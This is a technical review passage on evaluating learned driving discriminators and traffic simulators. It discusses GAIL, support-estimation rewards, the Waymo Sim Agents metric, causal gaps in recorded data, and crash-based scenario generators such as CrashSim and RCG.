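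Some sources for the rare groups exist. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo dataset collected for unusual and difficult situations, including a driver avoiding a falling scooter. *DISC* (2025) records hundreds of people responding to twelve staged accident scenarios as they drive through a city in a virtual-reality simulator. A simulator can show how a hundred people respond to the same emergency, instead of the single response that a road recording usually captures. However, people in a simulator are not in danger, so they may react differently on the road.

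A test that uses only crude examples of impossible driving is too easy. A discriminator may reject a car that jumps three metres sideways in a tenth of a second and still accept braking at 15 m/s², well beyond what ordinary tyres can do. The test should therefore include violations of several sizes. Trajectories made by editing recordings also need the same smoothing and rounding as the real ones, or the discriminator may reject them because of traces left by the editing.

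To count errors, the tester needs a threshold below which a score means rejection. The tester can choose the threshold at which the discriminator rejects 1% of ordinary driving by new drivers, then use it for every other group. A threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice after successful training, because the ideal score is then 0.5 for every segment and small errors determine which segments are rejected.

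Thresholds also mix up how often a situation occurs with how people act in it. Comparing two actions in the same situation avoids this. With an ideal discriminator, the odds that a segment is human are

D / (1 − D) = [p_human(s) / p_policy(s)] × [p_human(a | s) / p_policy(a | s)]

where s is the situation and a the action. The first factor is the same for both actions, so it can't affect which one scores higher. For each recorded emergency, the tester can pair the real response with an impossible one and report how often the real response scores higher. The result still depends on the policy through the second factor, so the tester should repeat the comparison with discriminators from several training runs. If the same swerve scores 0.1 in one run and 0.8 in another, neither figure deserves much trust.

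Changing one input at a time can reveal what the discriminator has learned. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) does this for a GAIL discriminator in a simulated game where a player moves a peg to hit a ball. The raw score fell steadily as the peg moved farther from the ball, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the score failed as a training reward. The expert's movements stayed within 0.2 m/s while the policy's reached 1.0 m/s, and the paper cautions that the discriminator may have told them apart by the size of the movements alone.

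The equivalent check for the pallet is to delete it from the input for a recorded swerve and compare the scores with and without it. A person is much less likely to swerve across a lane line on an empty road, so the score should fall. If it doesn't, the discriminator is scoring the swerve without taking into account the pallet that caused it.

### How an average hides the failures

Suppose a test contains a million human segments, of which 100 are near-crashes and the rest are ordinary driving. The discriminator rejects 1% of the ordinary segments and 60 of the near-crashes. The overall rate of false rejection is

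(9,999 + 60) / 1,000,000 = 1.01%

The overall rate would be 1.00% if the discriminator had accepted all 100 near-crashes and 1.01% if it had rejected them all, so a reader who sees only that rate cannot tell these discriminators apart.

Estimating separate rates requires enough examples in each group. If the discriminator rejects 60 of 100 independent near-crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate is about 50% to 70%. If it rejects 6 of 10, the interval is 26% to 88%. The tester can generate thousands of impossible trajectories, but a low false acceptance rate on them applies only to the kinds of violation the tester thought of.

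Researchers working on other driving models do report results for each group separately. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports collisions in 8% of predicted videos for routine clips and 86% for accident scenes half a second before impact. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the test contained.

### Unseen behaviour from the same expert

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, report one of the few direct tests of whether a discriminator recognises expert behaviour it was not trained on. They used four standard simulated locomotion tasks, in which a jointed body learns to hop, run or walk. After training discriminators on 4 expert trajectories, they scored 36 others, each 1,000 steps long. A step passed if its score was at least 0.5.

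The test compared an ordinary GAIL discriminator with one built on a diffusion model. The diffusion version adds random noise to a situation-action pair, and a network predicts that noise. The score is exp(−prediction error), so pairs whose noise the network predicts well score close to 1. Training lowers the error on expert data and raises it on the policy's data.

| Task | Unseen expert steps accepted by GAIL | Unseen expert steps accepted by DiffAIL |
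|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| Walker2d | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Ant | 81.7% | 98.8% |

The GAIL discriminators falsely rejected between 9.5% and 18.3% of the expert's steps. This was an easy test because all 40 trajectories in a task came from the same trained program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trajectories may be very similar and that this may explain GAIL's fairly good results. The test resembles scoring more of one driver's daily commute, so it gives little evidence of how the discriminators would judge driving in an emergency.

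It also measures only false rejection, so a discriminator that gave every input a score of 0.9 would pass 100% of the steps. A second experiment partly fills this gap by comparing the discriminator's total reward with the task's true reward. For DiffAIL, the correlation was at least 0.97 on all four tasks. For GAIL, it was 0.97, 0.54, −0.89 and 0.92, so on one task a higher discriminator reward went with worse performance. The type of discriminator evidently matters, but these results don't show that a diffusion discriminator would accept a swerve.

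### Scoring by closeness to the recordings

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation* (RED), proposed a score that does not compare human driving with a policy's driving at all. The method starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. For each situation and action, this network outputs a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, but only for the human recordings. The score for a new segment is

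r = exp(−σ · L)

where L is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and σ is set so that the human segments mostly score close to 1. The second network has practised only on human driving, so its error tends to be small near the recordings and larger elsewhere.

This is a form of support estimation, which means estimating which situations and actions have a non-zero probability under the expert's behaviour. The score is fixed once training ends and does not change with how the policy behaves, which removes one of the main difficulties in interpreting a discriminator.

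RED was tested on a simulated straight track with three lanes and randomly placed obstacles. The only demonstration was a single drive by a person, who avoided the obstacles at about 100 km/h. All the policies were first trained to copy that drive. The table gives the distance each covered without a collision, over five runs.

| Method | Average distance | Best run | Penalty for ending far from the data |
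|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 | No |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 | No |
| GMMIL | 2,024 | 3,624 | No |
| Autoencoder | 4,378 | 7,485 | Yes |
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 | Yes |
| Human driver | 7,485 | 7,485 | – |

GMMIL is related to GAIL but replaces the discriminator with a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of data. The autoencoder, another support estimator, scores a segment by how well a network can reproduce it.

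The last column makes the comparison hard to interpret. RED and the autoencoder received an extra penalty if a run ended in a situation unlike the demonstration, as happens after a crash, but GAIL did not. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of support estimation from the benefit of penalising crashes, and no later study seems to have repeated it with the same penalty for every method.

Wang and colleagues give a plausible reason for GAIL's poor result. After a discriminator update, the policy often failed to avoid an obstacle it had avoided before. In a much simpler task with two possible actions, they found that an oversized discriminator gradually overfitted and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the range. This fits the theory that too much capacity lets a network memorise its examples.

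RED's reward dropped to nearly zero in collisions and near-collisions, which Wang and colleagues describe as correctly identifying danger. But the demonstration contained only one careful drive, so almost anything else was unfamiliar. A skilful swerve around an obstacle closer than any in the demonstration could get the same near-zero reward as a crash. With σ = 5, a familiar lane change with an error of 0.01 would score 0.95, while a necessary swerve with an error of 1 would score 0.007.

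More data would help with the swerve but expose a different weakness of support estimation, which cannot distinguish rare manoeuvres from common ones. Human drivers occasionally do almost everything a car can do, so with unlimited recordings the support would include almost every possible action and the reward would be nearly the same for all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for experts who vary their actions.

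Systems that detect abnormal vehicle routes make the same mistake with unfamiliar trips. *CausalTAD* (2024) shows an older detector flagging a normal trip as anomalous because the training data had no trips between that start and destination. The paper's method adjusts for this and scores the trip as more normal. However, a route between two places is much simpler than an emergency manoeuvre, and a similar correction for driving would need a way to distinguish an unfamiliar situation from a strange response to it.

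RED also did badly when the same research group tested it with less data. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) kept only every twentieth step of the expert trajectories in six simulated control tasks. RED earned a reward of about 0 on HalfCheetah, where GAIL earned 4,605, and 1,057 on Hopper, where GAIL earned 3,827. RED's large advantage on the driving track therefore did not carry over to these two tasks.

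The 2020 paper multiplies the discriminator's score, D, by the support score, r. The best version of the reward is r × D, where a D of 1 means human. This made training more reliable on a simulated humanoid, which earned an average of 10,590 (standard deviation 52), compared with 10,133 (standard deviation 1,859) for GAIL with a similarly bounded reward. GAIL's larger spread came from occasional crashes.

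Multiplying by the support score can only lower the score of a rare manoeuvre. If a swerve has a support score of 0.01 and a discriminator score of 0.9, the product is 0.009. This protects against impossible manoeuvres that the discriminator accepts, but it also causes more false rejections. A tester could instead treat a low support score as a warning that the discriminator is extrapolating, and send the swerve to a human reviewer without giving it a low score.

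### Separating a driver from the neighbours' mistakes

The discriminators in these experiments scored one agent at a time, but traffic simulators usually control many. DecompGAIL addresses the false rejection described earlier, in which a well-driven car gets a low score because two of its neighbours collide. Guo and colleagues tested how serious the problem is by giving an ordinary discriminator 5 neighbours, 10 neighbours or every neighbour within 60 metres. With more neighbours, the average score fell and the scores varied more.

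Their remedy is to restrict what the discriminator can compare. One part looks at a car's own motion and the map, and produces a scene score S. Another looks at the motion of the car and one neighbour, and produces an interaction score I for each pair. No part receives two neighbours together, or a neighbour and the map. The reward for car i is

r_i = −log(1 − S_i) − Σ_j w_ij · log(1 − I_ij), with w_ij = 10 · exp(−d_ij / 2.5)

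where d_ij is the distance to neighbour j. If two neighbours collide, car i no longer loses reward for it through these scores. Guo and colleagues then add a share of the nearby cars' rewards to each car's own, to encourage driving that does not disrupt others. This brings back some influence from the neighbours, but the car's own score stays separate.

SMART, a traffic model that predicts each road user's next short movement, was trained further with each discriminator. The table shows results on 880 scenes from the Waymo validation data. The overall figure is a realism score from 0 to 1, and the collision figure measures how well the simulated collisions match the recordings.

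| Training | Realism score | Collision likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| Cloning, then ordinary GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| Cloning, then DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

The ordinary discriminator made the cloned model worse, and the decomposed one made it better. This is strong evidence that irrelevant neighbours were corrupting the reward. On the 2025 public leaderboard, DecompGAIL scored 0.7864 and the next entry 0.7858, so its lead over other approaches is much smaller than its lead over ordinary GAIL.

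Guo and colleagues also tried smoothing the score with a gradient penalty. The penalty improved the ordinary discriminator but reduced DecompGAIL's overall realism to between 0.7840 and 0.7865. They attribute the drop to the smoothed discriminator blurring the abrupt difference between touching another car and just missing it. The same reasoning suggests that if a discriminator has learned to score collisions near 0 and must change its score gradually, it will also give a score near 0 to a real driver who misses another car by ten centimetres.

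The decomposition also removes some useful information. A driver who sees two cars ahead about to collide may brake before either affects the driver's path. The driver is reacting to an interaction between neighbours, which the discriminator's input leaves out. The weights also fall quickly with distance. If the distances are in metres, a neighbour 5 metres away has a weight of 1.35 and one 25 metres away has a weight of 0.0005. On a fast road, the interaction score would contribute almost nothing until an emergency was nearly over, although reinforcement learning can pass some later reward back to earlier actions.

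The paper shows scores for a few individual scenes. They stay near 0.5 in two uneventful runs and fall very low when a simulated car leaves the road or hits another. A simulated near-collision also receives a low reward. Guo and colleagues treat these low values as correct, which is reasonable for mistakes by a policy. But nobody scored a real near-collision for comparison, so the discriminator may give low scores to close encounters in general, including those in human driving.

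### What the Sim Agents score measures

The realism score in these results comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the most widely used benchmark for simulated traffic. The benchmark scores a whole simulator and does not use a discriminator. For each test scene, the simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The evaluator uses those versions to estimate how probable the real continuation was.

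Rahmani and colleagues describe nine measurements. Four concern motion: speed, acceleration, and their equivalents for turning. Three concern other road users, namely the distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the vehicle leaves the road. The 2025 version adds traffic-light violations. For each measurement, the evaluator averages the log-likelihood of the recorded values over time and converts it back to a number m between 0 and 1. The final score is

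M = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_j · m_ij

for N scenes and weights w_j that sum to 1. Collisions and road departures typically count double.

This design rewards a simulator for covering the range of things people do. If drivers sometimes turn left and the simulator always goes straight, the recorded left turns will have a low likelihood. But the average is too coarse to measure performance in rare events, and a simulator could fail completely in every emergency swerve and still rank first. The test set has about 44,000 scenes, so the gap of 0.0006 between the top two entries in 2025 equals the difference between a perfect score and zero in about 26 scenes.

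Using 32 versions also limits what the evaluator can detect. If people swerve in 1% of situations like the recorded one, a perfect simulator has a 72% chance of producing no swerve in 32 attempts. An impossible manoeuvre in one of the 32 versions lowers the score for that scene by only about 3%, because the other 31 still match the recording. Since almost no recordings contain a crash, a simulator whose drivers never crash does best on the collision measurement, even though real drivers do crash.

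Errors in the recordings also affect the score. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* estimates from a manual review that noise puts the recorded human vehicle over the road boundary in about 6% of scenes, which lowers the score of simulators that stay on the road. That estimate refers to the 2024 rules, which the organisers planned to revise. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the evaluator's likelihoods cover only selected road users, favouring those with long enough recorded tracks. The paper therefore also counts abnormal events among all moving road users, which would catch a strange manoeuvre by a car that the official likelihoods don't cover.

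A higher realism score does not imply safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755 but collided more often than a policy trained mostly by driving against copies of itself, which scored 0.725. For a sense of scale, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules, under the 2024 version of the score.

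Developers have also begun to train models directly on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses a version of it as the reward for reinforcement learning, and an entry of that name scored within 0.0007 of DecompGAIL on the 2025 leaderboard. A high realism score for such a model is mainly evidence that training succeeded, much like the naturalness figures of Hao and colleagues. DecompGAIL's result is more informative because its reward came from a discriminator, although Guo and colleagues used the score to choose some of its settings.

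### Reactions that recordings cannot show

All the tests so far compare a model with what people did in recorded traffic. Someone who tests an automated vehicle also needs to know what people would do if that vehicle did something new. Models learn from passive observation, but their users need answers about interventions, a mismatch that Rahmani and colleagues call the causality gap.

Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 cases of a car braking hard on a motorway. In 990 of them, the car brakes for a queue that the driver behind can also see. That driver has already started to slow down, and brakes half a second after the car in front. In the other 10, the braking surprises the driver behind, who takes a second and a half to respond. A discriminator that doesn't receive the queue as input will learn that people nearly always brake within half a second of the car in front.

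Suppose a developer tests an automated car that sometimes brakes for objects that aren't there. Each time, the braking surprises the driver behind, so a realistic driver would take the extra second to react, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres. The discriminator gives a higher score to the faster reaction, so the simulation will contain too few rear-end collisions. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the error, because they have the same 99 to 1 ratio.

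In causal notation, the recordings provide P(response | car ahead brakes), while the tester needs P(response | do(car ahead brakes)), where "do" means that someone imposed the braking regardless of the traffic. The two are equal if the model's input includes everything that influenced both the braking and the response, and the recordings contain enough examples of that braking in those conditions. The input is incomplete if it omits the queue, and the recordings lack examples if the automated car does something human drivers never do.

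Under this argument, recordings are still useful for common situations, since most lane changes and gaps in traffic have many recorded examples from which a model can learn the usual reactions. But no test on passive recordings alone can certify a model's reaction to an unprecedented action. Rahmani and colleagues suggest using automated vehicles in controlled trials to probe how people respond. Driving simulators such as the one in *DISC* are a safer alternative, where an experimenter can stage the same sudden braking with and without a visible queue.

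### Finding rare manoeuvres in existing data

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) did not use the Sim Agents score for the part of *ECoSim* that generates traffic departing from the recordings, because the score rewards similarity to the recorded future. Their method of finding unusual behaviour is useful for building a test. They ran the SMART model over the Waymo data and picked the 0.1% of scenes whose recorded motion was hardest for the model to predict. Among these they identified eight kinds of behaviour, including weaving across several lanes, threading between stopped cars, tight merges, aggressive U-turns and turning in a plaza.

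The scenes selected for their low likelihood under SMART are recorded manoeuvres, so a discriminator should accept them unless the track contains an error. Someone has to inspect each scene, because a real U-turn and a tracking fault can both have a low likelihood. The selection also reflects what SMART in particular has failed to learn. A discriminator with a similar network and the same training data may have the same gaps, so the tester should add scenes found by simple rules, such as hard braking or a short time to collision.

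ECoSim can also supply misplaced manoeuvres. Chen and colleagues encoded each rare behaviour as a compact code and used it to steer a vehicle in another scene. The collision rate was 15.7% when that vehicle was chosen for its similar surroundings and 31.8% when it was chosen at random. Many of the random transfers probably put a real manoeuvre where nobody would attempt it, which is a harder test of false acceptance than a car jumping sideways. A person would still have to label the results, because some random transfers will be plausible and some matched ones won't. Chen and colleagues did not score any of these scenes with a discriminator.

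### Detectors for unfamiliar driving

A separate detector could warn that a driving situation is out-of-distribution, so that nobody relies on the discriminator's score there. Recent research on trajectories has concentrated on warning about errors in motion prediction. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor the errors of a model that predicts where road users will go. They build on CUSUM, a standard method that adds up evidence of a change:

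C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the prediction error at time t and k is the error expected in normal conditions. The detector raises an alarm when the total, C, exceeds a limit h. If k is 1, h is 3 and the error jumps to 2, C reaches 4 after four steps and triggers the alarm. A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

Guo and Su found that even in real traffic, prediction errors often fall into distinct low and high groups depending on the driving context. Their method estimates which group applies and adjusts the detection threshold, which reduced detection delays and false alarms on large trajectory datasets. Delay matters a great deal in a moving car, because a swerve may last only a second or two, but less to someone grading a finished simulation, who can examine the whole manoeuvre before deciding whether to trust its score.

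Other detectors use different signals. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) detects changes in the distribution from the gradients of a trajectory predictor, and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) aims to provide mathematical guarantees for its monitor. *DOSE3* (2025) applies diffusion models to trajectories of position and orientation. These methods could help show where a driving score needs checking, but detecting that a swerve is unfamiliar does not establish whether a person would make it.

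Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that distribution-based anomaly scores depend mainly on modelling assumptions and are not calibrated directly against observed collisions. A detector's alarms therefore can't replace a test group of real near-crashes.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 tests a driving discriminator on real near-crashes and reports how many it falsely rejects. The closest evidence is the handful of simulated failures that Guo and colleagues scored, and every collision in them came from a policy.

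## Adding records of crashes and near-crashes

If ordinary recordings contain too few emergencies, the obvious remedy is to add recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of driving model, none of them a discriminator. Their experiments show what models miss when they learn only from ordinary traffic, and discriminators trained on the same kind of data share this problem. The experiments don't show how adding such recordings would change a discriminator's scores, so we have to return to the formula for the ideal score.

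### What drivers do before a crash

*RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding) is a method for generating hard tests, and its developers made a small but useful count of emergency behaviour. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents and discarded those with poor images, too little footage before the incident or an unavoidable collision. About 144 crashes remained, involving 385 road users. Software estimated each path, and people labelled what each road user did and whether it made the situation safer or more dangerous.

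| Response | Made it safer | Neutral | Made it more dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 142 | 7 | 14 | 163 |
| Swerved | 86 | 5 | 20 | 111 |
| Sped up or reversed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No evasive manoeuvre | 0 | 40 | 83 | 123 |

The labels add up to 403 because some road users responded in more than one way. Nearly a third made no evasive manoeuvre. Swerving increased the danger in 18% of cases and braking in 9%. A discriminator that measures naturalness should accept every response in the table, including the 117 that increased the danger.

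The developers selected videos that showed subtle or reactive behaviour, so these proportions don't represent crashes in general and probably overstate how often people respond.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstructed trajectories from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, including crashes and near-crashes. In these records too, vehicles mostly slowed down in the last four seconds before impact, and they braked harder as the collision approached.

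### World models that predict a safe ending

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, in this case by generating video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* compares two existing models, Vista and GEM, with a new one, the neutral world model (NWM), which was trained on ordinary driving and on dashcam videos of real accidents.

The test used 100 accident scenes that ended in a collision involving the car with the camera. Each model received a single image and the path the camera car then drove, but not how anyone else would move. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Reviewers who did not know which model had made a video then judged whether it showed a collision. They did the same for 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection and 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving.

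| Model | Collision predicted 0.5 s before a real one | Collision predicted in uneventful clips from the accident collection | Collision predicted in nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | At most 1% |
| NWM | 86% | 8% | At most 1% |

The outcome is seldom in doubt half a second before impact, so uncertainty about the future can't explain why Vista and GEM missed so many collisions. Each model avoided the crash in nearly two-thirds of the scenes. Either the camera car left its intended path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In one side collision, Vista made the other vehicle, a van, disappear.

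The comparison does not isolate the effect of the accident videos, because NWM also had an extra training term that emphasised the parts of the image around other road users, and its training videos looked like the test videos. The uneventful clips from the same collection rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that NWM predicts a crash whenever it receives footage of that kind. But there were only 50 of these clips, so the 95% confidence interval for its false collision rate on them runs from 3% to 19%.

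Crashes also made up 41% of NWM's training clips, far more than their share of real driving. Suppose 1 in 10,000 clips of real driving ended in a collision. A model that predicted 86% of those collisions, but also predicted a collision in 1% of the other clips, would make more than 100 false predictions for every correct one.

The researchers then tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions. They took 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark for automated driving, in which two driving systems proposed different paths. In each scene, one path scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. The world model generated a video of the outcome of each path. A hand-written formula then rated the videos and paths for safety, progress and comfort, and the program chose the path with the higher rating.

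The chosen paths scored an average of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with NWM, while always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Since the path that failed scored less than 0.2, NWM must have chosen the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of the scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The road trial was much smaller, with six runs in which someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van travelling at about 2 to 4 m/s. A person drove the van, and the researchers later tested whether each model selected braking or continuing at ten moments from each run. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista was right in all 30 moments and NWM in 27. Once the dummy was crossing, NWM selected braking in all 30 moments and Vista in only 9.

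Moments from the same run resemble each other, so six is a more realistic sample size than 30. NWM never failed to brake in those six runs, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. NWM also took 23 seconds to generate each video, which is far too slow for a moving car.

### Crash generators built on ordinary traffic

STRIVE and LD-Scene generate crashes for testing automated vehicles by pushing models of ordinary traffic towards collisions. STRIVE searches its model's compressed representations of traffic motion until it finds a crash, while LD-Scene steers a diffusion model with guidance written by a large language model.

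Peng and colleagues compared the results with the SHRP2 crashes. Real drivers mostly braked before impact, but the simulated cars in STRIVE and LD-Scene mostly kept accelerating towards the vehicle under test and showed little emergency response. We would expect this from optimising for collisions against a prior that contains few emergencies, since braking would make a collision less likely.

Peng and colleagues developed CrashSim to correct this. It divides a crash into four stages: intention formation, risk awareness, emergency response and collision. Fixed rules assign the stages from the vehicles' motion:

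- Risk awareness starts when the time to collision falls below a threshold, the closing speed rises above one, or the distance shrinks to a set fraction of its starting value.
- Emergency response starts when the car brakes while stricter versions of these conditions hold, or when it brakes very hard in any conditions.
- Collision starts when the gap between the vehicles has closed.

Everything before risk awareness counts as intention formation. Despite their names, the stages don't measure what a driver intended or noticed. A driver looking at a phone enters "risk awareness" as soon as the gap gets small enough, and a driver who swerves around a hazard without braking never enters "emergency response".

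To generate a crash, CrashSim takes an ordinary scene from nuScenes and follows four steps.

1. GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, receives an overhead picture and a description of the scene, along with statistics on how often each type of crash happens. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict and a manoeuvre for it.
2. The program searches a library of SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes for the closest match. It narrows the search by type of interaction, then by event, then by eight-second window. If no window is similar enough, the program continues without a crash example.
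3. The first two seconds of the window serve for matching. From the other six, the program copies how far the vehicle moved and turned in each half-second, and applies these changes from the chosen vehicle's current position.
4. A diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic generates the motion of all the surrounding vehicles. Guidance pulls the chosen vehicle towards the copied path, the timing of its stages and a collision with the tested vehicle. It also discourages leaving the road and hitting anyone else.

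CrashSim uses the real crashes only for guidance, so it needs fewer of them than it would take to train a generator. Peng and colleagues removed the main parts one at a time to measure what each contributes.

| Measure | Real crashes | CrashSim | With one part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the crash sequence spent in emergency response | 32% | 22% | 12% (no crash library) |
| Total variation distance from the real mix of five broad crash categories | 0 | 0.093 | 0.281 (no scene analysis by GPT-4o) |
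| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real mix of sixteen crash types | 0 | 0.078 | 0.185 (no scene analysis by GPT-4o) |

Adding the crash library halved the gap in emergency response. Each broad category's share was within 9.3 percentage points of its real share. Lane-change crashes remained too common because nuScenes contains many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

Part of this agreement comes from the method itself, as it did with the naturalness reward of Hao and colleagues. The guidance pulls the simulated car towards the acceleration and stage timings of a SHRP2 event, and the evaluation then compares both with what appear to be the same SHRP2 records. GPT-4o likewise receives the crash statistics before the researchers measure how well the generated mix matches the real one. The results show that CrashSim can carry features of its library into new scenes. A comparison with crashes from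 another source would be a better test of realism.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving systems on it. The gap between the best and worst systems' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes to 0.58 on nuCrash. nuCrash evidently reveals differences between the systems that don't show up in ordinary traffic, but unrealistic crashes might reveal them too.

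CrashSim also generates the other vehicles' motion based on the tested vehicle's recorded path. If a driving system takes a different path, another car may brake for a collision that will no longer happen. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work.

### When leaving the road is realistic

*RCG* uses crash data to choose an adversary's path rather than to generate one. Its developers trained a network on the Waymo Open Motion data to represent each piece of driving as a point, with similar behaviour close together. They then adjusted the network using the 385 trajectories from the accident videos. In each test scene, a separate model proposes 32 paths for the adversary. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the tested vehicle's paths in earlier runs, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. RCG can't produce an emergency manoeuvre that the separate model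 never proposes.

Two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, choose among similar candidates using hand-written criteria such as closeness to a collision. *RCG* substitutes its own criteria, trains drivers against the resulting adversaries, and measures how often the drivers complete a route. The rates below are averages over seven kinds of test.

| Adversary used in training | Success | Crashes | Left the road |
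|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash data | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash data | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Success rose by three to four percentage points, mostly because the drivers stayed on the road more often. Crash rates hardly changed. In the version based on SEAL, leaving out the accident trajectories lowered success from 42.8% to 38.4%, below SEAL's own 39.8%, so the accident data seem to account for the improvement. The evidence is limited because success rates in a single kind of test often varied by several points between training runs.

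SEAL's measure of realism penalises adversaries that leave the road. *RCG* drops this penalty on the grounds that drivers commonly leave the road in real crashes, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. Three people worked on both papers, so the change partly revises their own earlier position.

Peng and colleagues take the same view as SEAL and treat a low rate of road departures as evidence that CrashSim is plausible. They have a practical reason to discourage departures, since a path copied from one road to another can run off the new road merely because the two roads have different shapes.

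Swerving onto the verge is natural behavior when a driver does it to avoid a head-on collision, but drifting onto it for no reason usually isn't. To distinguish the two, a model needs input that shows both where the road ends and what the driver was avoiding. *RCG*'s similarity network receives no map, because maps of the accident sites may be unreliable or missing, so it can't distinguish the verge from a lane.

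Kuefler and colleagues gave their discriminator an off-road signal, so it would probably reject a driver who escapes danger by steering onto the verge. Crash records would help only if they included the road edge.

### Simulating how people avoid collisions

Psychological models offer another way to fill the gap. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) simulates a driver that acts to keep what happens close to what it expects and prefers. The researchers are from Delft University of Technology and Waymo.

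The model represents several human limits explicitly. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows. It can't detect very slow growth, so it responds late when a distant car brakes. It expects other drivers to follow the rules and considers a wider range of possibilities once one of them breaks a rule.

At each step, the program calculates how badly the simulated driver's current plan fits its preferences and adds the result to a running total. When danger appears, the driver keeps its plan until the total reaches a threshold, then compares a limited number of new ones. It prefers plans that avoid a collision or reduce its severity, maintain speed and a safe distance, and don't require harsh braking or steering. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

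Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a situation where a car pulls out at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduces the timing of people's responses, the manoeuvres they choose and how they carry them out. The junction result is the best evidence because the researchers hadn't fitted the model to that situation.

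Such a model can simulate the same emergency a thousand times and give the proportion of drivers who brake, swerve or crash, which a single recording can't do. But each situation needs its own hand-written traffic norms. The model has been tested only on conflicts with another vehicle that does not react, and nobody has shown that it responds to a pallet in the lane as people do.

It also matters which drivers the model represents. Waymo (2026) assesses how well its own cars avoid crashes using a version called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it describes as a "careful, competent" driver. That is a sensible standard for an automated car, but training examples drawn from ReD would leave out many drivers who react late or not at all.

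### Why usable crash records are scarce

*RCG* uses 385 trajectories, while the Waymo dataset has millions of tracks. If the 144 crashes in *RCG* were spread evenly over the sixteen crash types that Peng and colleagues use, there would be nine of each type. If none of the nine included a swerve, drivers might still swerve in up to 28% of such crashes (at 95% confidence).

The available records are also a skewed sample. Surveillance footage covers only places where someone has installed a camera, and dashcam collections contain only videos that people kept and shared. The SHRP2 records avoid much of this selection because they cover volunteers' driving whether or not anything happens, but volunteers may not drive like everyone else. CrashSim's library describes conflicts between pairs of vehicles, so it wouldn't cover a driver who hits only a pallet.

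Trajectories from video are less accurate than measured ones. For the accident videos, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* estimates the camera car's path from the images and then smooths it with a filter that has a standard deviation of ten frames. Like the smoothing of the highD recordings, this probably makes sudden braking look more gradual.

Companies that develop automated vehicles have better data, since their cars measure surrounding traffic continuously. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in the industry in 2023 to find out why companies rarely share this data. All twelve saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that many automated cars in the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly record the same streets.

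The interviewees worried that the data would reveal to competitors how a company defines a dangerous event, how its sensors and machine learning systems work, and where its vehicles fail. They also regarded knowledge about safety as a commercial advantage. They worried less about privacy, because most companies already blur faces. Liability was also a concern, and one interviewee pointed out that many rare events involve drivers doing something illegal. Motorists might refuse to let companies record them if the recordings could become evidence.

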